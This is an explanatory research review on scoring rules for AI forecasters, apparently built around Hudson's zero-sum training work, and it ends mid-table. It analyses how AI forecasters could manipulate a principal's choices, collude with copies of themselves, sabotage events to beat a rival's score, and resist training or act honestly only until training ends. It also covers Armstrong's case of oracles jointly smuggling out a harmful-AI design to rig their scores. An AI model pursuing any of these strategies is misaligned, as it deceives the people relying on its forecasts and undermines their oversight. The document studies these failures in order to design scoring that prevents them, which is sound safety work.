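In the earlier example, surgery works 80% of the time and the drug 5%. If Bob forecasts 50% for both, Alice expects to outscore him by 0.09 if the patient gets surgery and by 0.2025 if the patient gets the drug. If the principal averages the forecasts, Alice can get the drug prescribed by reporting 0% for surgery and an honest 5% for the drug, which makes the averages 25% for surgery and 27.5% for the drug.

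In general, an honest forecaster's expected lead over its rival is the divergence between the truth and the rival's forecast. A better-informed forecaster therefore prefers the action for which the rival's forecast is most wrong.

### A rival who is wrong about one action

Suppose action A has a 60% chance of a good outcome and action B has a 10% chance. Alice knows this. Bob believes the chances are 50% for A and 52% for B, and reports those figures. The principal is optimistic, so it uses the more favourable forecast for each action.

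If Alice is honest, the principal rates A at 60% and B at 52%, and takes A. She expects to earn (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.01. If she reports 50% for A and stays honest about B, the principal rates A at 50% and B at 52%, and takes B. She then expects to earn (0.10 − 0.52)² = 0.1764. Her false forecast for A is never scored, and the principal gets a 10% chance of a good outcome instead of 60%.

Bob is happy with this choice too. He thinks Alice's 10% for B is 42 points too low, so he also expects to score 0.1764. As with the wagerers who never change their minds, both players expect a positive score even though their scores add up to zero.

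How much Alice can influence the principal's choice depends on what Bob gets wrong and how the principal combines the forecasts. The table shows which action the principal takes when Alice reports whatever earns her the most.

| Bob's forecast for A | Bob's forecast for B | Optimistic principal takes | Averaging principal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | A |
| 60% | 52% | A | B |
| 50% | 45% | A | B |
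| 50% | 52% | B | B |
| 50% | 65% | B | B |

Alice can steer an averaging principal more easily because reporting 0% for A lowers the principal's estimate to half of Bob's forecast. She can't lower an optimistic principal's estimate of A below Bob's forecast. To get an optimistic principal to take B in the second and third rows, she would have to exaggerate B's prospects so much that she would be further from the truth than Bob. The last row shows a weakness of optimism. The principal takes B even if Alice is completely honest, because Bob's 65% is the most favourable forecast for any action.

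Increasing the forecasters' rewards doesn't help. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study experts with an outside stake in a decision, such as a climate scientist with ties to a company that builds flood barriers. They prove that no finite budget rules out manipulation, though a larger budget can reduce it by making the outside stake less important. But Alice's stake comes from the score, so if the principal multiplies every score by ten, she also gains ten times as much from steering the principal to B.

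### What being chosen reveals

Bob could protect himself by thinking about when his forecasts count. The principal takes B only if Alice hasn't reported more than 52% for A, so Bob can infer something about her forecasts if B is chosen. Each forecaster therefore wants to report what they would believe about an action after learning that the principal had chosen it, which may differ from what they believe now. Hudson sees this as a major obstacle to honest forecasts from people with private information.

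The problem arises even if the forecasters are equally well informed but know different things. Suppose everyone knows that surgery works 60% of the time. A new drug works either 80% or 20% of the time, and before any studies, the two rates are equally likely. Alice and Bob have each read a different study of the drug. Each study independently has a 75% chance of identifying the correct rate.

| Studies a person has read | Chance that the drug works |
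|---|---|
| Two favourable | 74% |
| One favourable | 65% |
| One favourable, one unfavourable | 50% |
| One unfavourable | 35% |
| Two unfavourable | 26% |

Suppose Alice's study is unfavourable, so she believes the drug has a 35% chance of working. If Bob is honest, an optimistic principal will prescribe the drug only if Bob reports 65%, meaning his study was favourable. Given both studies, the drug then has a 50% chance of working. If Alice reports 35%, she and Bob are both 15 points away from that and expect to tie. If she reports 50%, she expects to outscore him by 0.0225 whenever the principal prescribes the drug. So she gains by overstating the drug's chances, although she has no wish for the patient to get it.

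If Bob also reports 50% after an unfavourable study, a forecaster with a favourable study has a reason to understate its result. Suppose Alice's study is favourable. If she reports 65%, the principal prescribes the drug whatever Bob says, and she loses to him whenever his study was unfavourable. She does slightly better by reporting just under 60%, so that the principal prescribes the drug only if Bob recommends it too. But if Bob does the same, the patient gets surgery even when both studies favour the drug.

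Honest forecasts would also mislead the optimistic principal. If one study is favourable and the other isn't, the principal goes by the 65% forecast and prescribes a drug that has a 50% chance of working, even though surgery has a 60% chance. Auction bidders face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Hanson has long studied a related problem in decision markets, which he calls decision selection bias. In these markets, traders estimate what will happen if an organisation makes each possible decision. For example, they might estimate a company's share price if it dumps its chief executive and if it doesn't. If the board knows something the traders don't, its decision reveals some of that information. The price for "dump" then partly reflects the circumstances in which a board would dump its chief executive, not just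 the effect of doing so.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes a similar criticism of futarchy, Hanson's proposal to use such markets in government. It compares the problem to one in medical statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so taking vitamin D may lower the risk of death by much less than this difference suggests.

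In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson attributes the bias to new information that may come out after traders set the prices and may influence the decision. In the drug example, that information is the other forecaster's report. Alice and Bob could avoid the problem if they saw each other's forecasts and kept revising their own until neither had anything left to learn. They would then learn nothing new from the principal's choice.

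### Would repeated forecasts converge?

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that would together keep forecasters with private information honest, and came to doubt that any such pair exists. Hudson conjectures instead that some pair would work over repeated rounds of public forecasts. Under those rules, forecasters who start from the same prior beliefs and receive private information would converge on the beliefs they would hold if they pooled everything they knew.

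The conjecture resembles the economist Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people with the same prior beliefs can't disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge. But people can agree without pooling their information. Suppose Alice sees the result of one fair coin flip, Bob sees the result of another, and the question is whether the two match. Both honestly say 50%, however many times they repeat their forecasts, although together they know the answer. The conjecture therefore needs a condition that excludes such cases, unless the forecasters can report more than a probability.

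Economists have found such a condition for prediction markets. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a 2012 result by Ostrovsky about "separable" contracts. Roughly, a contract is separable if no price can match every trader's own estimate of its value while that value remains uncertain, so some trader always has a reason to move the price. Under a market scoring rule, the price of a separable contract ends up reflecting everyone's information in every equilibrium, even if the traders plan ahead and try to mislead each other.

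This is difficult to extend to zero-sum scoring. A market's sponsor pays traders for their information, but in a zero-sum contest between two forecasters, anything that helps Bob hurts Alice. Suppose the principal will prescribe the drug anyway and asks for two rounds of public forecasts, but scores only the second. Alice's study is favourable, and Bob is honest and trusts her. If she reports 65% in the first round, both end up with all the information and tie. If she reports 35%, Bob's final forecast is 24 points too low whichever study he read. She has learned what his study found from his honest first forecast, so she expects to outscore him by 0.0576.

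The principal could deter this particular lie by scoring the first round equally, because the false forecast would then lower Alice's score by 0.09 on average. But a proof of the conjecture would have to rule out every profitable lie over many rounds, including lies that change which action the principal takes. Hudson thought this might take as much work as proving the corresponding result for markets.

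AI forecasters might also fail to pool their information even when in theory they should. Galanis gave private clues to groups of three AI agents and had them trade separable contracts under a log market scoring rule. In the two easiest settings, the typical market ended with a probability of almost 100% on the right answer. This fell to 73% in a harder setting and 50% in the hardest, where each agent knew two of three yes-or-no facts and had to work out whether exactly two of the three were true. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier settings but not in the hardest, where they avoided some confident errors by staying near 50%.

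In some markets, the agents in the main experiment could also post public comments, which usually revealed much less than their private notes. The agents became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even when it had several rounds left. Galanis concludes that they had some idea of the value of secrecy but couldn't plan a strategy over several rounds. Bluffing might be harder to detect in agents that could.

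### Copies and close rivals

Two copies of one model avoid both problems if they receive the same inputs, because they then have the same information and the principal's choice adds nothing to it. Each copy must still treat the other's forecast as fixed, and whether the copies would cooperate instead is a separate problem. The second copy, however, gives the principal no new information, whereas a different model might.

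A principal with two differently informed models could run two copies of each and score each copy only against its twin. This solves the problem with actions A and B. Alice's twin also knows that B has a 10% chance, so Alice gains nothing if the principal takes B. If her twin hides A's 60% chance, Alice can gain by reporting it. But pairing doesn't solve the problem with the two studies. If Alice's study is unfavourable, the principal still prescribes the drug only when Bob and his twin recommend it. By reporting 50%, Alice can outscore a twin who honestly reports 35%.

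Another idea is to run two instances of one model and alter each one's input slightly at random. For example, if a model predicts which films someone will like from 1,000 of their ratings, each instance could receive the list with ten ratings changed. Neither instance would then have a predictable advantage. But equal reliability doesn't guarantee honesty, as the example of Alice and Bob's equally reliable studies shows. Small changes are safer because the gains grow with the square of the gap between the forecasts. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who knows the truth gains only 0.0001 from a rival's one-point error. Hudson worries that a small change in the input might sometimes cause a big jump in the forecast, and that models would distort their forecasts in anticipation.

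Hudson tested a similar idea in a toy environment, using dropout (randomly switching off parts of a neural network) to get two different forecasts from one model. Zero-sum training still prevented the model from learning to manipulate the principal, and Hudson takes this as evidence that differences in information needn't lead to dishonesty. The evidence is limited because dropout makes forecasts differ at random, without giving one forecaster a lasting advantage that it could learn to exploit.

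Separate models of similar ability might also have similar beliefs, which would make it hard for one to guess where the other was wrong. Trying to exploit a suspected mistake might then not be worth the risk. But that risk can be small. Suppose Alice knows that Bob will report 50% for A, but not whether he will report 52% or the correct 10% for B. If she hides A's true chance, she gives up a certain 0.01 for a chance of gaining 0.1764. This raises her expected score if she thinks Bob has more than about a 6% chance of being wrong about B. Hudson regards similar ability as a stopgap that would probably fail for sufficiently powerful models.

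No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that zero-sum scoring keeps forecasters honest when they have different information. The published version of Hudson's paper leaves this question for future work and suggests studying how forecasters learn each other's information over time. Boeken and colleagues mention Hudson's approach as a notable solution, but their own methods score a single forecaster.

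Other recent work studies private information or competition in different settings. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) studies how a firm can use the private forecast of a manager who has a personal stake in whether the firm expands, but the manager has no rival forecaster. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a person who consults several AI advisers with different goals. The person can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser if a weighted average of the advisers' goals matches the person's own, but this result is about the advisers' goals, not accuracy scores. Hudson expects any solution for forecasters with different information to be a proof that ordinary zero-sum training is good enough, not a more complicated scoring rule, but thinks there is a decent chance that no such proof exists.

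## What if the forecasters cooperate, or act on the world directly?

Hudson's proofs about choosing actions require forecasters to have the same knowledge. Two copies of one model meet this requirement, but they may also cooperate easily. The proofs mostly concern whether a forecaster can gain by changing its own report while the others keep theirs. Forecasters might instead change their reports together, or one might change the event by means other than its forecast.

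### What colluding forecasters can gain

Forecasters can profit by colluding under ordinary scoring rules. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) describes three forecasters who think the chance of rain is 20%, 40% and 60%. The principal pays each of them a dollar minus the squared difference between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Honest reports earn the group $1.84 if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If all three report their average, 40%, the group earns $1.92 or $2.52. They can share the extra eight cents so that each of them earns more whether or not it rains.

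Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event allows this if its curve G is smooth. Each report is a tangent to G, and the average of several different tangents is a straight line strictly below the curve. If we slide this line upward until it touches the curve, it becomes the tangent at some other report. If the forecasters all switch to that report, their average score rises by the same amount whether or not the event happens.

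In zero-sum scoring the total is fixed, so a group that includes everyone can't gain from the scores alone. A smaller group can still gain at the expense of outsiders. Suppose the forecasters at 20% and 60% collude and both report 40%, while the third honestly reports 40%. If all three had reported honestly, the third would have won 0.04 in either outcome, because the other two disagreed. Now all three score zero, so the colluders together keep that 0.04. Chun and Shachter show that a coalition's gain is proportional to the share of the wagers that outsiders hold. With many players and equal wagers, the most profitable coalition has half the money.

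Forecasters can collude without knowing it. A web portal could collect people's forecasts, pay each person what their own forecast would have earned, and submit the same forecast for everyone. It would make a guaranteed profit whenever its customers disagreed. The principal would see a false consensus and couldn't tell which customers were accurate. But a principal who uses the Brier score and only wants the weighted average of the forecasts would still get the same average.

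When a sponsor subsidises the market, traders can profit as a group even if all of them cooperate. In the earlier market with a hundred equal traders and an opening forecast of 50%, the public forecast was almost exactly 60%, the accurate value. If the traders maximise their joint winnings instead, they all report 67.5%, as a single forecaster would.

### Collusion-proof rules

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper mechanism could rule out this kind of riskless profit. Freeman and colleagues found one that does, as long as no report comes too close to 0% or 100%. If n forecasters report p_1 to p_n, with sum P, forecaster i receives

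(P − n/2)^k + k(x − p_i)(P − n/2)^(k−1),

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and k is a large even number. A coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports. Raising that sum increases the payment if the event happens and decreases it if it doesn't, so no change pays in both cases.

For five forecasters who report between 10% and 90%, the proof requires k above 35. By the paper's rough estimate, the principal might then have to pay as much as $10 trillion. Scaling the payments down would leave forecasters with almost nothing at stake when their average is near 50%.

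The rule also rewards predictable events. If all five forecasters know the true chance q and report it, each has an expected score of (5q − 2.5)^k. With k at 36, raising q from 60% to 90% multiplies this score by about 5 × 10²¹.

For two forecasters, subtracting one score from the other already prevents joint gains. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), by Neyman and Roughgarden, showed that larger groups can also be scored with strictly proper rules that no coalition can exploit for a riskless profit. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, gives a formula for such rules. With three forecasters, each receives their own quadratic score minus four times the score of their rivals' average forecast, plus a term proportional to the probability the rivals gave to the actual outcome. If that term is negative, three forecasters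 who all know the true probabilities expect to earn more when the event is harder to predict. So this version prevents collusion but loses the indifference between outcomes that made zero-sum scoring attractive.

### A lie that costs nothing

Even when there are only two forecasters and their scores add up to zero, they lose nothing by telling the same lie. In the earlier example, surgery works 50% of the time and the drug 25%. Suppose Alice and Bob both report 20% for surgery. Each scores zero, as they would if both told the truth, and the lie is unstable only because either could expect to gain 0.09 by reporting 50% instead. Edwards makes the same point about forecasters who share a belief and all misreport it in the same way.

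The lie can become attractive if the forecasters care about something besides their scores. Suppose Alice and Bob each value having the drug prescribed at 0.01 points. The table shows their expected payoffs with an optimistic principal, with Alice's listed first.

| | Bob lies | Bob is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice lies** | 0.01, 0.01 | −0.09, 0.09 |
| **Alice is honest** | 0.09, −0.09 | 0, 0 |

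This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each forecaster does better by being honest whatever the other does, but both do better if they both lie than if they are both honest. If they meet only once and can't make a binding agreement, they tell the truth. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to respond to a broken agreement by being honest from then on. Breaking the agreement earns 0.09 once, while keeping it earns 0.01 each time, so the lie can last if they expect at least nine meetings, including the present one. If the drug were worth more than 0.09 to each of them, each would lie even without an agreement.

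### When the rival is a copy

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of one AI with the same inputs. What they do depends on how the AI reasons about its own choices.

A causal reasoner considers only the effects of its choice. Alice's report doesn't cause Bob's, so she holds his fixed and compares the two entries in one column of the table. Honesty is better in both columns. Bob reasons the same way, so they both tell the truth.

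An evidential reasoner doesn't hold its copy's report fixed, because it treats its own choice as evidence about what the copy will do. A functional reasoner doesn't either, because it regards both reports as the output of a single computation, so choosing one settles the other. If Alice reasons in either way, she compares only the two boxes in which she and Bob do the same thing. She lies, because lying together is worth 0.01 and being honest together is worth nothing. People call cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

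Whatever Alice reports, she expects Bob to report the same, so their scores always cancel. If the AI reasons this way and cares only about its score, it has no reason to prefer one report over another. Even a very weak preference about the patient's treatment is then enough to determine what it reports. An absolute Brier score would still reward the AI for accuracy and predictability.

Some doubt about whether the copy will act the same way helps a little, but it can be too small to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose both copies are about to lie, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will switch to honesty if she does. Her expected gain from switching is only a tenth of 0.09, or 0.009, which is less than the 0.01 she would lose. Giving the copies slightly different inputs does not help. If both apply the same reporting policy to inputs that vary in the same random way, neither has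 an advantage, so each expects a score of zero whatever the policy is.

Hudson's result that competition removes the incentive to influence the action therefore depends on each copy treating the other's report as fixed. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model reasons this way and keeps doing so. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would ignore all the effects of its predictions and anything else that depends on those predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default.

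### Oracles that trade with each other

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warn in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers. Stuart Armstrong has studied a design called the counterfactual oracle. A random device occasionally erases its answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle is scored only when that happens, so it gains nothing from influencing its readers. Armstrong later noticed that two such oracles could defeat this safeguard by helping each other.

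Suppose each oracle hides a design for a harmful AI in its answer. If the device erases the first oracle's answer but people read the second's, they might build the harmful AI, which would then arrange for the first oracle to get the highest possible score. The second oracle loses nothing by helping, because it earns no score when people read its answer. The first oracle helps the second in the same way.

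An oracle that joins this trade gives up some accuracy, but it loses points for this only if the device erases both answers. Suppose the device erases each answer 1% of the time, independently. Then when the first oracle is scored, people read the second's answer 99% of the time. The trade benefits an oracle if the points it gains from a rigged score are more than about a hundredth of the points it loses for an inaccurate answer.

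Making one of the oracles a causal reasoner isn't enough to prevent a trade. If the other oracle commits to the trade first, and the causal reasoner can read its code, the causal reasoner now earns more by joining in. Armstrong proposed an oracle that first assumes that it, and any copy of it, will give a fixed default answer. It works out what everyone else would do in that case, then chooses its best reply as if its choice affected nothing else. A potential partner that expects the default answer gains nothing by offering a trade.

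This remedy can bring back the original problem when applied to zero-sum scoring. Suppose the default answer is 50% for every treatment. Alice then treats Bob, her copy, like the uninformed rival in the earlier example, where surgery works 80% of the time and the drug 5%. If the principal averages the forecasts, she again reports 0% for surgery, Bob does the same, and the patient gets the drug. This happens without collusion, because each tries to exploit a mistake the other didn't make. An optimistic principal would prevent this, unless a tie between two 50% ratings went to the drug.

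Armstrong acknowledges other drawbacks. The oracle acts on a false model of the world, and it would design a successor that reasons differently. The oracle also has to distinguish itself from its copies, because otherwise it would choose a policy for all of them.

Whether oracles answer in turn or simultaneously also affects whether they can cooperate. Armstrong considers oracles that can each send only a message too short to contain a dangerous plan. If they answer in turn and see the earlier messages, each can add a piece of such a plan, and even causal reasoners will do so if the finished plan rewards them all. Causal reasoners can't do this if they all answer simultaneously.

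### Does training prevent collusion?

A common reply is that training would remove the collusion. If a training method adjusts one copy's report while holding the other's fixed, it rewards the copy that breaks the agreement, whether or not that copy reasons superrationally. To keep colluding, a model would have to resist its training, by interfering with the updates or by never trying the reports that would score higher.

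This reply is strong when a small step toward honesty raises the score. If both copies report 40% for an event with a 60% chance that they can't influence, the first one to report 41% beats the other by 0.0039 on average. But in the surgery example, moving the forecast for surgery from 20% to 21% doesn't change the treatment, so it doesn't change the score. During training, a copy has to jump past 25% before honesty raises its score, unless the principal sometimes chooses treatments at random.

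A method that compares whole models by how well each scores against its own copies can't detect the lie, because every model scores zero. It would have to test them against different models. And if a model can tell when training has ended, it could be honest until then and collude afterwards.

### Sabotage that surprises a rival

Even forecasters who never cooperate may act on the event directly if they can send messages, edit code or trade. An oracle that only answers questions can influence the event only through its readers.

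Suppose Alice helps build a product that has a 90% chance of launching on time. She could secretly delay the work and cut the chance to 20%. Bob doesn't know this and forecasts 90%.

| | Launch left alone | Launch sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| True chance, which Alice reports | 90% | 20% |
| Alice's expected absolute Brier score | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Alice's expected score minus Bob's | 0 | 0.49 |

Sabotage would lower Alice's absolute score by 0.07, because it would make it harder to predict whether the launch will be on time. But it would raise her relative score by 0.49, because Bob's forecast would then be 70 points too high. Making an on-time launch certain would raise her relative score by only 0.01. When rivals expect a good outcome, a relative score rewards a forecaster much more for preventing it than for making it more likely.

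Bob can't solve this by expecting sabotage. If he forecasts 20%, Alice leaves the launch alone and wins the same 0.49. In equilibrium he forecasts 55%, she sabotages half the launches at random, and she expects to win 0.1225 per launch. Hudson's arrangement, in which Bob reads Alice's published forecast before making his own, doesn't help if she can act after he has answered, because Bob can allow for how readers will react to a forecast but not for a secret decision Alice hasn't made yet.

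Prediction markets already take bets on events that one person can decide. In October 2025, people used Kalshi and Polymarket to bet on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would use on its earnings call. Near the end of the call, its chief executive said he had been following the market, then read out "Bitcoin", "Ethereum", "blockchain", "staking" and "Web3". He seems to have meant it as a joke, but anyone who knew his plan could have profited. The trading in Bitcoin just before Polymarket's five-minute contracts settled, described earlier, looks like a more deliberate attempt to change an outcome.

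### Paying forecasters to want the right outcome

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, ask which mechanisms avoid rewarding sabotage. Their examples are a market on a terrorist attack and a company's internal market on a product launch. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster a reason to make the principal worse off. According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), experts in Shi, Conitzer and Guo's model can act on the event after they report.

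For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who can change the true chance q and then report it expects a score of G(q), so the curve G must never fall as q moves in the direction the principal wants. If the principal wants the launch to be on time, G must rise all the way from 0% to 100%. The Brier curve, −q(1 − q), falls until 50%. Adding a bonus of 1 for an on-time launch turns the curve into q², which always rises. In the example, Alice would then expect 0.81 if she left the launch alone and 0.04 if she sabotaged it. The condition also removes her incentive to sabotage the launch after she reports, because a curve that never falls has no tangent with a negative slope, so no report leaves her better off if the launch is late.

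A relative score with a fixed rival forecast r between 0% and 100% can't meet this condition on its own, because an honest forecaster's expected payment, D(q, r), falls as q approaches r from either side. Under the Brier score, adding a bonus of 2r fixes this, so a bonus of 2 is enough for any rival forecast. But any forecaster might be the saboteur, so the principal has to offer the bonus to all of them. With ten forecasters, the principal pays 20 if the launch is on time, whereas the zero-sum scores alone cost nothing.

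Shi and colleagues prove that such high costs are unavoidable. With n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay roughly n times as much as one that isn't aligned. A similar result holds when the mechanism must allow for uncertainty about what the principal wants, or when forecasters can take only certain actions. The principal can't avoid these costs by shrinking all the payments, because the mechanism must also give forecasters enough reason to be honest. In a correction to the paper, Shi and colleagues define this as a minimum incentive c. For every fixed report a forecaster could submit without thinking, there must be some belief under which telling the truth earns at least c more.

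The expense matters less for an AI in training, because its reward is only a number. But the principal still has to know which outcome is better and measure the right thing. For example, a bonus for launching a product on time also rewards an AI for launching a defective one on time.

Large bonuses also make forecasts less honest when readers react to the forecasts. In the earlier example with a fixed point of 60% and an influence of 0.3, Alice does best to publish exactly 60% under Hudson's arrangement. If the principal adds a bonus of 2 for the event, so that Alice never has a reason to prevent it, she does best to publish 100%, although the true chance is then 72%.

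## What does competition do to AI models in training?

A scoring rule can reward influence over events without producing a model that seeks influence. Ordinary supervised training treats the recorded outcome as given, even if the forecast helped to cause it, so it doesn't reward exaggeration. In the earlier example with a fixed point of 60% and an influence of 0.3, this training would lead a model to forecast 60%, not the 67.5% that earns the best Brier score. We therefore need to know how a model could come to pursue a better score through influence before we ask whether competition helps.

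### How a model could learn to use its influence

Hudson describes four routes, one of which is search. A model might compare the expected scores of possible forecasts and choose the forecast with the highest, either because its developers built it to do this or because training happened to produce that behavior. If it modeled its readers accurately, it would calculate a higher expected score for 67.5% than for 60%.

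Competition can also shape models through selection. Developers might train many versions of a model and keep the ones with the best scores, or customers might drop the forecasting company with the worst record. Either process favours high scores however the forecaster obtained them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a recommendation system that developers judge by how well it predicts users' clicks. The system can improve its predictions by learning about its users or by changing who uses it and what they want. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they warn that a change in the training method can make the system start acting on it.

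A model might also generalise badly from past events. Its forecasts can't change the past, so aiming to report its beliefs and aiming for the highest score lead to the same forecast on every training question. A model that has learned to aim for the highest score will behave well until people start acting on its forecasts. The last possibility Hudson raises is that future developers may build powerful models without using gradients, which guide the small step-by-step adjustments of current training.

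Reinforcement learning is a more direct route. The developer samples forecasts from the model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If people read each forecast before the event, their reactions affect its score. Training then favours 67.5% over 60%, even if the model never plans anything.

### A toy world with eight actions

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that describe the situation. A neural network with random weights sets the true probability of each outcome, given the situation and the action. A second network, the forecaster, predicts those probabilities for every action. The principal has randomly generated preferences and chooses an action by softmax, so actions that look better are more likely to be chosen, but every action has some chance.

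The forecaster earns a log score for the action taken. Hudson deliberately let the training method take account of how each forecast would change the principal's choice, so manipulation paid from the start. The experiment compared three versions of the training:

- no intervention, with an absolute score
- a zero-sum score against an identical copy, whose forecasts the training method treated as fixed
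- a zero-sum score between two different forecasts from the same model, produced by dropout

With no intervention, the forecaster became the most accurate of the three on the actions that the principal took, because it steered the principal toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving at about the same point. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and utility kept rising, and utility ended higher. Hudson plots the results but doesn't give the numbers in the text, and reports that the differences from the absolute score are statistically significant.

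Manipulation reinforces itself under the absolute score. If the forecast for an action is poor, the forecaster loses points whenever the principal takes that action, so training pushes the forecaster to make the action look worse. Training also discourages any correction that would make the principal more likely to choose the action. The forecast therefore stays poor, and the forecaster still has an incentive to steer the principal away from the action.

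We can see from the algebra why an identical copy prevents this. Let π_a be the chance that the principal takes action a. If the forecaster reports p_a, its rival reports r_a and the truth is q_a, the forecaster's expected relative score is

Σ π_a × [S(p_a, q_a) − S(r_a, q_a)],

added up over the actions. A small change in the forecasts can alter the chances π_a, and it can alter the forecaster's own scores S(p_a, q_a). When the rival is an identical copy, every bracket is zero, so altering the chances gains nothing. Only the reward for accuracy remains. Training against an exact copy is therefore almost the same as telling the training method to ignore the principal's reaction, and its success here was to be expected.

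Dropout is a more informative test because the two forecasts differ and the brackets are no longer zero. Each forecast can then gain some score by steering the principal toward actions on which it happens to be more accurate than the other. Hudson found that the dropout version performed about as well as the exact copy.

### Removing manipulation that a model has already learned

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate the principal, and tested the two zero-sum methods against a simpler remedy, which removed the principal's reaction from the training calculation. Hudson compares that remedy to training on historical data alone.

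The exact copy and the simpler remedy gave much the same results, as the algebra predicts. The dropout version removed the manipulation faster, reached higher accuracy and gave the principal more utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the simpler remedy but not over the exact copy.

Hudson has offered two explanations. In the 2024 preprint, Hudson suggests that dropout led the principal to take a wider range of actions during training. In the published version, Hudson suggests that small differences between the forecasts help training when it gets stuck. If one forecast is more accurate about a neglected action, that forecast gains when the principal takes the action, and the model then gets feedback on the action. Neither version reports a test that distinguishes between the two explanations.

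The results hardly changed when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score, used more than two forecasts, averaged the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one, or trained the model on historical data first. They also held when Hudson modified the experiment to bring it closer to the case of a cautious principal, who never takes an action that looks worse than the median.

This is good evidence that zero-sum training removes an incentive that the training method is actively optimising for. But the experiment can't show how likely the four routes are, because Hudson built the incentive in. The forecaster could influence the world only by choosing among eight actions, and it couldn't cooperate with its rival because training held the rival's forecasts fixed. A large language model might also distinguish controlled exercises from real use. Hudson acknowledges that a model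 could learn to avoid manipulation only in the training scenarios, but considers this a somewhat unnatural way to generalise.

### Training a model against its own answers

Developers already train language models with a score that looks zero-sum. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, the model answers the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

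If there are G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, subtracting the group average gives

r_i − group average = ((G − 1)/G) × (r_i − average of the other answers).

The last bracket is exactly the zero-sum score, with the model's other samples as rivals. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses that bracket directly.

For events that forecasts can't affect, the subtraction doesn't change what the model learns on average. Suppose the model gives report p with probability π(p), and let ∇ ln π(p) be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that report more likely. On average, training moves the parameters in the direction

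Σ π(p) × (r(p) − b) × ∇ ln π(p),

where the sum runs over all possible reports, r(p) is the expected reward for p, and b is the baseline. If b doesn't depend on p, it contributes −b Σ π(p) ∇ ln π(p). This equals −b ∇ Σ π(p), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Making one report more likely has to make others less likely, so a bonus that every report receives can't favour any of them. The baseline only makes the updates less noisy. As Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, including an answer's own reward in the average just shrinks the expected update by the factor (G − 1)/G.

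When forecasts can affect events, the incentive to influence them depends on whether the developer scores the samples on the same outcome. If each sample has its own outcome, perhaps because the developer runs each one in a separate copy of a simulation, a sample's effect on its readers doesn't change the other samples' scores. The baseline then cancels out as before, and training on relative scores rewards influence just as much as training on absolute scores does. In the 60% example, a sample of 67.5% beats one of 60% by about 0.002 on average under the Brier score.

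Now suppose the developer takes two samples, publishes one at random, and scores both on the outcome that follows. If the published forecast makes the event more predictable, both samples benefit. A sample that forecasts 60% now beats one that forecasts 67.5% by about 0.004, and in this example 60% is the best report whatever the other sample is. The proof that the baseline makes no difference fails here because the published report changes the outcome and therefore the rival's score. This is why competition can remove the incentive. It doesn't always do so, since choosing the published forecast at random still rewarded jumps between fixed points in the bank run example.

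### Dividing by the spread

Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This divisor depends on the outcome, which distorts forecasts just as it does in a ratio skill score.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's samples lie between 69% and 71%. Under the Brier score, the samples' scores span 0.012 if the event happens and 0.028 if it doesn't. Dividing the scores by their spread makes the two ranges equal, so mistakes count for less when the event doesn't happen. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds of the event by 0.028/0.012, or 2.33, so training favours a forecast of about 84%. Once the samples cluster there, the distortion is larger and training favours about 93%, and the forecasts keep moving toward certainty.

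The log score leads to the same sequence, as does every smooth, strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event. By the representation theorem, a small increase in the report p changes the score in proportion to g′(p)(1 − p) if the event happens and −g′(p)p if it doesn't. When the samples lie close together, the ratio of the two spreads is therefore p/(1 − p), whichever rule the developer uses. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern for the log and Brier scores in simulations and conjecture that it extends to strictly proper rules in general.

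They then trained forecasters with the log score in two settings. The first had 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own random probability of "yes". In the second, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether reducing the activity of a given gene would have a strong effect on cells. The answers came from real laboratory experiments. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

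| Method | What it does to each reward | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Subtracts the group average, divides by the spread | 23.9 | 29.2 |
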